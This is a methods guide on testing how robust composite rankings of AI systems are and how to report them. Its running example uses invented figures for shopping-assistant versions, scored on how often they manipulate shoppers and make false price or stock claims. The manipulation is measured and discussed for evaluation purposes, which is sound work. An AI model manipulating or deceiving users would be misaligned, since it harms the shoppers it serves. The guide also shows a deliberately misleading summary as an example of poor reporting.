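### Changing the formula and the scale

The third test recalculates the index with other reasonable formulas. In the earlier comparisons of scales and formulas for the shopping assistant, each of the three versions ranked first at least once. The report should name the leader under each formula, including formulas that don't support the headline.

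Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, show how to report such a test. They measured how far eight models shift from reporting experts' views to stating their own when a user asks them to. They ranked the models by an index that combines a word-list count, a judge-graded metric and a numerical comparison of the answers' meaning, with a bonus for consistency. They then recalculated the ranking with other weights, without the bonus, and with each of the three metrics alone.

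Every formula that combined the metrics kept the same four models at the top and the same two at the bottom. The order within the top three depended on the scoring rule, so Liu and Ren don't name a winner. They separate the conclusions that hold across these choices from those that don't, which is more useful to a reader than calling the ranking robust.

The scale of each component needs the same test. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports such a test for a competition between teams building AI agents. The organisers varied the weights on planning and execution, and multiplied a third component by factors from 1 to 100. The average tau with the official ranking was 0.61, so roughly one pair of teams in five was reversed. The multiplier had a larger effect than the weights, because increasing it took the third component from hardly affecting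 the ranking to determining it.

### Resampling the test items

The first three tests treat the scores as exact. The fourth, called a bootstrap, checks whether the lead could be due to the particular conversations in the test. The company draws 1,000 conversations at random from its 1,000, allowing repeats, recalculates the index, and repeats the process several thousand times. If all three versions served the same test shoppers, it should draw shoppers and keep their three conversations together, so that each draw still compares the versions on the same shoppers.

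For A and B, a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer as a bootstrap. A leads by half a point, and the margin of error on that lead is about ±1.1 points from the three yes-or-no metrics alone, if the two samples are independent. B would come first in roughly a fifth of the resamples, and probably more often if we included the variation in helpfulness scores. The report should give the interval for the difference and the share of resamples in which the leader stays first.

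Liu and Ren resampled their 104 test questions 1,000 times. The intervals for the top three models overlapped, and all three were above the interval for the fourth. Liu and Ren also defend a boundary between sixth and seventh place, but the published intervals for those two places overlap (0.530 to 0.684 and 0.418 to 0.589). They asked each model every question only once, so the intervals don't include the variation between repeated answers. Resampling also can't reveal an error that affects every item, such as a judge that is too lenient.

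Which items are counted can affect a ranking more than how they are weighted. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on interactive behavioural experiments, ranks models in the same order under four weightings when the average includes every session, but second to fourth place can change when it includes only sessions with a measurable result. One Qwen3 model's score rises from 26.4 to 48.3 because only 41 of its sessions were measurable. A company that discards failed conversations should calculate the ranking both with and without them.

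### Why some rankings hold

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems only if each scores higher than the other on at least one metric. In that case, the size of the overall lead helps determine how much the weights must change to reverse the order. Rankings are therefore most stable when the metrics are strongly correlated and the gaps between systems are large.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven models run a simulated online clothing store. The benchmark's index gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliable service and 10% to attending the store throughout. Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated the index with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and then with business results alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places both times.

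All seven models have a perfect attendance score, and the business and reliability scores put 20 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order, so no positive weights could reverse those 20. The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall scores are only 0.014 apart. They change places if enough weight is moved from business to reliability to bring the business weight below about 59%.

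The comparison with people is less stable than the ranking of models. Human experts scored 0.708 overall and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700. The humans were more reliable, but the model leads slightly when only business results count. The human average also includes some second attempts, and it would be 0.656 with only the first completed attempt at each task.

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could find and follow written procedures, called skills. A model scores zero on a task if it never opens the relevant skill. Otherwise, following the prescribed steps counts for 70% of its score and avoiding forbidden actions counts for 30%. The ranking stayed the same when the steps counted for 50% or 75%. At 25%, two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in one of the two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

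In that harness, the gate probably determines most of the ranking. The top three models opened the right skill in at least 94% of runs, while the bottom four did so in less than half. The weights affect only the scoring after that step. Changing the harness affected the ranking more than changing the weights did. GPT-5.5 led in Claude Code but came third in Codex, where Claude Opus 4.8 led.

Changing rubric weights can affect the ranking just as little. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, tripling the weight of any one category of criteria moved no model by more than one place.

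A profile that emphasises privacy considerably changes the order of the models at the top of aiXamine's ranking. The best 15 are within 7 points of each other overall, but their privacy scores range from 48.4 to 91.1 and have little correlation with most of their other scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard's metrics are strongly correlated, but its leader still changes often, probably because the gaps between models are very small.

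Sha and Zhao also prove that if two standardised metrics have a correlation of r, no positively weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, this limit is 0.99, so an average represents both well. The shopping assistant's helpfulness scores and its share of unflagged conversations have a correlation of −0.98, so the limit is about 0.1 and any blend of the two will misrepresent at least one of them.

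The choice of systems can change the sign of a correlation. Scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning test MuSR correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Evaluators should calculate correlations for the systems they are choosing between.

### Stable rankings that rest on a bad metric

A ranking can pass all these tests even if one of its metrics is faulty. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on financial tasks with three rule-based and six judge-graded metrics, and ranked them by the plain average. On the published scores, dropping any one metric swaps at most one pair of neighbouring models, and the leader never changes. Raising the weight of the rule-based metrics from a third to a half also swaps only one pair.

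Two of the rule-based metrics reward doing very little. One measures how few steps an agent takes compared with a reference solution, and the other measures how rarely it repeats a call. Qwen-3.5-9B got a perfect score on both but only 0.109 for choosing the right tools. Cao and colleagues explain that such weak models look efficient because they make very few calls, or the wrong ones. The two perfect scores make up more than half of the model's total. The model still ranks last when either metric is dropped, so dropping one metric at a time does not reveal the problem.

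The same test can miss an error that several metrics share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all six judge-graded metrics, and Claude models took the first two places. Dropping one of these metrics leaves five from the same judge. Dropping all six leaves Claude Opus 4.6 first, but GPT-5.4 overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place. This change doesn't prove that the judge was biased, because the rule-based metrics measure different things.

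Even the rule-based scores aren't fully independent of the models being ranked. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the candidate reference solutions, an LLM judge selected the best, and experts reviewed them. A model may score higher simply because it works the same way as the reference. To check for this, evaluators would need reference solutions from people or from models outside the comparison.

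## Writing the report: what to print and disclose

Readers can spot a faulty metric or dispute a weight only if the report includes the individual metric scores and their weights. For the shopping assistant, these fit on one page with a table, a plot and a few lines about the index.

### The results page

Every figure below is invented, as before, and the brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Version | Manipulation rate, corrected (judge, lower is better) | False claims (program, lower is better) | Task success (program, higher is better) | Helpfulness, 0 to 100 (judge, higher is better) | 5% limit on manipulation |
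|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8% (9.8 to 15.8) | 9% (7.2 to 10.8) | 84% (81.7 to 86.3) | 92 (91.1 to 92.9) | Fails |
| B | 1.3% (0 to 3.3) | 1% (0.4 to 1.6) | 79% (76.5 to 81.5) | 78 (77.1 to 78.9) | Passes |
| C | 0% (0 to 0.5) | 1% (0.4 to 1.6) | 74% (71.3 to 76.7) | 70 (69.1 to 70.9) | Passes |
| Conversations per version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | |

A note under the table should give the judge's raw flag rates (12%, 3% and 1%), its sensitivity and specificity, and the size of the calibration set, so that a reader can repeat the correction. The note should also include a warning that nobody has checked the helpfulness scores against human grades. The intervals around these scores assume a standard deviation of 15 points between conversations. They look precise, but they account only for chance in which conversations were tested.

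The page also needs intervals for the differences between versions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. The warning is sensible, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good.

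B and C show why. Their intervals for manipulation overlap, but both depend on the same estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate, so an error in it would move both rates in the same direction. In a direct comparison, B manipulates about 2.6 more shoppers per hundred than C (1.0 to 4.1), if the judge's error rates are the same for both. This is more than the gap between 1.3% and 0% because C's corrected rate was −1.3% before the cut-off at zero. The difference between A and B is 11.5 points (8.6 to 14.5).

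The plot shows the trade-off between helpfulness and manipulation, with dashes for the manipulation intervals and a dotted line at the 5% limit:

```
Helpfulness
 92 |               :             ---------A*--------
 90 |               :
 88 |               :
 86 |               :
 84 |               :
 82 |               :
 80 |               :
 78 |----B*-----    :
 76 |               :
 74 |               :
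 72 |               :
 70 |C*             :
    +-------------------------------------------------
     0              5              10             15
     Corrected manipulation rate (%)
```

An asterisk marks a version that no other version beats on both helpfulness and manipulation. All three have one, because each gain in helpfulness comes with more manipulation. A fourth version with a helpfulness score of 75 and a manipulation rate of 6% would not, since B is more helpful and manipulates less. The 5% limit still eliminates A, even though A has an asterisk.

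The index comes last, with its formula:

- Index: the plain mean of the four metrics, after subtracting the two harm rates from 100. A scores 88.5, B 88.7 and C 85.8.
- Switching weight: A would overtake B if helpfulness and task success had more than 50.7% of the total weight instead of 50%. Between the two versions that pass the limit, B leads C unless those two metrics have less than about 9%.

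### The summary

Many readers will see only the summary, so it should include the gate result and the main loss as well as the main gain. The page supports these three sentences:

> Versions B and C met the 5% limit on manipulation that the company set before testing, but version A did not. A placed the most correct orders (84%), but it manipulated an estimated 12.8% of shoppers and made false claims about price or stock in 9% of conversations. B placed 5 more correct orders per hundred than C, but probably manipulates 1 to 4 more shoppers per hundred.

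The summary leaves out the helpfulness score because the company hasn't validated it. It also doesn't name a winner between B and C. The company can recommend one, but it should give its reason in a separate sentence so that readers can tell the recommendation from the measurements.

A misleading summary could use the same test results:

> Version A is the best assistant we have tested, with an overall score of 88.75. It is 18% more helpful than version B and completes more orders than any other version. Safety remains high, with 88% of conversations free of manipulation.

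All the numbers come from the test, but 88.75 is the index before the correction for the judge's errors. Even without it, A's half-point lead was within the margin of error. "18% more helpful" comes from dividing 92 by 78, which makes sense only if a score of 0 means no help at all and every point is worth the same. The 88% sounds high without B's 97% for comparison, and it counts as honest every conversation that the judge didn't flag. The summary also omits the false claims and the failed limit.

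### What to disclose

The results page needs an appendix with enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation or find a mistake in it:

1. The judge's model, exact version, settings and full prompt. Zhang's experiment showed how far rewording a prompt can move a rate, so a flag rate means little without the prompt behind it. If the judge grades each conversation several times, the appendix should also give the number of gradings and the method of combining them.

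2. The judge's agreement with people, separately for each metric. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested how far 12 commercial models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They compared their judge with three experts. The rank correlation was 0.78 for how well a model resisted repeated pressure and 0.63 for how usable its harmful answers were, and one pooled figure would have hidden that gap. The judge's scores were also 23.8 and 18.4 points above the experts' on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, a limit that readers could not have inferred from the correlations alone.

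3. The rule's code, or an exact account of its logic. A label such as "accuracy" can refer to an exact match or to something looser, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out. For the false-claim check, readers need to know whether the program recognises "nearly gone" as a claim about stock.

4. The weights, the limits of each scale, and the reasons for them. The company should name who chose them and state the resulting trade-offs in plain units. Otherwise readers can see that the weights are equal but not whether anyone considered what that implies.

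5. The choices that the company fixed before it saw any results. These include the 5% limit, the weights, the judge's prompt and the treatment of missing verdicts. A dated record protects the company from the suspicion that it picked the limit to suit B.

6. The results for each conversation, where the company can release them. With one line per conversation, a reader can count the 110 successful conversations that were also flagged, try other weights, or check whether two versions fail with the same shoppers.

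The fifth item also affects how the company develops its judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to adjust prompts and settings on separate data from the final test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Its advice concerns prompts for the model under test, but the same problem arises with judges. If the company rewrites the judge's prompt until the verdicts match the calibration labels, the sensitivity it measures on those labels will be too high, so it needs fresh labels for the published figure.

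ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous technical content, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers could train on. Evaluators can still describe how they built the withheld data and share it with trusted outsiders. If a report omits details, McCaslin and colleagues accept a statement in it from an independent body that has seen them. The shopping company has less to withhold, but it should remove personal details if any of its test conversations came from real customers.

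ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Here the company is testing its own product, and the first page should make that clear.

### Missing, refused and rerouted items

Some results will be missing, and the rule for handling them can decide whether a version passes a gate. Suppose the judge returned no usable verdict for 40 of B's conversations, and all 30 flags came from the other 960. Leaving out the 40 gives a raw flag rate of 3.1%. Counting them all as flagged gives 7%, or 6.4% after correction, which is above the 5% limit. The true rate is probably much closer to 3.1%, but it may not be exactly that, because a judge may be more likely to fail on unpleasant conversations. The report should give the number of missing verdicts for each version and state the rule for handling them. If the two extremes fall on different sides of a limit, people should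 read the conversations without verdicts.

Gaps are larger when someone compiles a comparison from other organisations' reports. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) collects public evidence on ten models across seven indicators, including capability, resistance to attack, privacy and transparency. It estimates 13 of the 70 values and marks each estimate with a dagger.

Marking estimates is good practice, but the marks need a clear definition. A second table in the same paper, which shows where evidence was available, labels 27 of the 70 values as estimated. For resistance to 100 attack attempts, the first table marks one model's value as an estimate, while the second marks eight. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the tables use different definitions, but a reader who saw only the first would assume that nine of the ten values were measured directly.

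An average can also include estimates without marking them. The paper's core safety score for DeepSeek V3.2 is 0.498, which equals the mean of four indicators. Two of them are estimates, but the score has no dagger. If each estimate could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest unmarked values in the table, the score could be between 0.48 and 0.65, and the model could rank anywhere from ninth to sixth. Printing this range beside the score would show readers how much the result depends on the estimates. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend similar checks but don't report them, and they advise against using the table as a ranking.

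Refusals are harder to handle because the right treatment depends on the claim. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Users who reached the model through its programming interface got a refusal if a classifier flagged their prompt, unless they had arranged for the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators dealt with this:

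- Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score. They made up about 8% of the tasks in its index.
- Vals AI published one score with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.
- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part.
- The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days.

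Fable 5's accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond was 93.18% under one of Vals AI's two methods, which ranked second, and 55.56% under the other, which ranked 94th. Its overall Vals Index score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone reading only the index would have missed the problem.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail about the next version to work out a third score. On SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 23 of 267. The last row below follows from these counts and the two published scores:

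| Treatment of tasks with fallback help | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's result | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Count as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Leave out | 41.8% | 86.5% |

The same SRE Bench runs can therefore produce scores that differ by a factor of almost four. The first row estimates what customers get with the fallback on, and the second estimates what they get with it off. The third is closest to what Fable 5.1 can do when it answers by itself, but it covers only the 67 tasks without fallback help. Those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest, so a fair comparison would score the other models on the same 67.

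A report should print counts as well as percentages. For Agents' Last Exam, the article gives a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on the tasks with fallback help, and 22.0% overall. Those rates imply that about 15% of the tasks had fallback help, but the article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35%. Counting the affected tasks as failures would give an overall pass rate of 19.3% if the share is 15%, and 14.8% if it is 35%. A table of passes and attempts would show which share is correct.

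Evaluators can print these counts only if their software records which model gave each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* reports that Inspect, a widely used testing program, records the model behind each output.

When a score exists only for some items, the report should also give the share of items without one. Jin and colleagues rate severity only when a model gives a harmful answer, so they always print severity beside the share of requests that produced no harmful answer. They also separate refusals written by the model from replies that the provider's filters silently dropped, which reached 78.6% for one system. A change to those filters could alter the results even if the model stayed the same.

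### When a grader or a component changes

Companies will want to compare this year's assistant with last year's, often after changing the judge or the test. What they have to rerun depends on what changed:

| Change | What to rerun | What to stop comparing |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, version, settings or prompt | Grade every version's saved conversations again and repeat the calibration | Old and new judge-graded scores |
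| The program's code or tolerance | Score every version's saved outputs again | Old and new scores on that rule |
| The test shoppers or tasks | Run every version on the new set | All old and new scores |
| Weights, scales or formula | Recalculate the index for every version | Old and new index values |
| The assistant only | Run the new version, and check the judge's error rates on a sample | Nothing, if the error rates are similar |

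Most of these changes are easier to handle if the company has saved its conversations. It can grade last year's assistant with a new judge even if that assistant no longer runs. If the test shoppers change, though, it would need new conversations, which the old assistant can't produce. In the first report after a change of judge, it is worth printing both judges' scores on the same conversations, so that readers can see how much of any change in the scores comes from the judge.

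In June 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index. It replaced three tests with newer versions, removed the instruction-following test IFBench because it no longer separated the leading models, and changed the weights. The largest component, GDPval-AA, also got a rotating panel of judges, a higher turn limit, and a new scale on which 1,000 represents human performance.

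Claude Fable 5, with fallback, scored 64.9 on the earlier version and 60 on the new one. A reader who compared its new score with another model's 62 on the old version would wrongly rank the other model higher. Artificial Analysis published the full list of weights with the new scores, and it still runs IFBench separately, so readers who care about instruction following can find those results.

Old and new results can also appear on the same page. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists an accuracy of 66.54% at the top, while the June release note below it gives a Vals Index score of 75.15%. Neither figure has an explanation beside it, so a reader can't tell whether the test, its components or the treatment of refusals has changed. A version number and date next to each score would help.

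The International Network recommends numbering test versions the way programmers number software. In "v1.0.0", the first number changes with the design, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Even a bug fix can change scores considerably, so the company should rescore all its versions after any fix that affects grading.

A modified test also needs its own name or version. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols. OpenAI made the answers open-ended for its o3 model report, to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores from the two formats aren't comparable.

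### What the standards ask for

Several voluntary standards cover the disclosure of automated graders. They offer much less help with combining different metrics:

| Guidance | Scope | Details of automated graders | Combining scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network (2026) | Automated tests, mostly of capabilities | Validation against people, saved judge logs, the same grader for all models | How to combine repeated attempts at one item |
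| STREAM (2025) | Chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' reports | Model and modifications, instructions, a sample prompt, number of gradings, agreement with people or another judge | Unequal weights for questions within one test |
| ISED | Evaluations in general | Prompt, model version, extent of human checking | The equation or code behind each metric |

None of the three explains how to weigh one metric against another, such as helpfulness against manipulation. The International Network comes closest, advising evaluators to choose a statistic that suits the purpose, such as a mean for typical performance or a worst case for risk. That advice is about summarizing a single metric, but the same reasoning supports a gate.

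STREAM has the most detailed requirements. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of its 28 criteria, and only information in the report itself counts. A company that referred readers to another paper for its judge's prompt would lose credit. This is strict, but it saves readers from piecing the method together from several documents.

STREAM's criteria cover only the reporting, so a high score doesn't mean the test was good. A developer who didn't validate the judge can still earn full credit for the criterion on judge validation by briefly explaining why in the report. For the shopping assistant, such an explanation would satisfy the criterion but leave the manipulation rate uncorrected.

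Manipulation also falls outside the scope of much of this guidance. The International Network excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as the manipulation flag. NIST's voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, has a similar emphasis. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it as focused on measuring capabilities. The shopping company can use these documents' advice on judges and intervals, but it has to justify its own limit on manipulation.

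NIST's separate guidance on statistical models, AI 800-3 (February 2026), distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions, and NIST wants evaluators to specify which one they report. The intervals on the shopping assistant's results page are for the second kind. They describe how each version would probably do with other shoppers like those in the test, but not with different ones, such as shoppers who write in another language.

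AI 800-3 also recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. In a test with 22 models and three benchmarks, they often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods. Better intervals for each metric don't determine how to weight the metrics in a combined score. NIST's report on the pilot of its own index, CoRIx, leaves the weighting of indicators to future work.

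The International Network notes that the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations by developers of the most capable models to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result should follow from the test, apply outside it, and come out the same when someone repeats the work. A judge with unknown error rates makes internal validity hard to demonstrate, and an undisclosed prompt makes reproducibility almost impossible.

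The code does address manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that pressures individual shoppers into buying extras probably doesn't meet that definition. METR's draft leaves developers to set their own measurable threshold for manipulation, much as the shopping company had to choose its own 5%.
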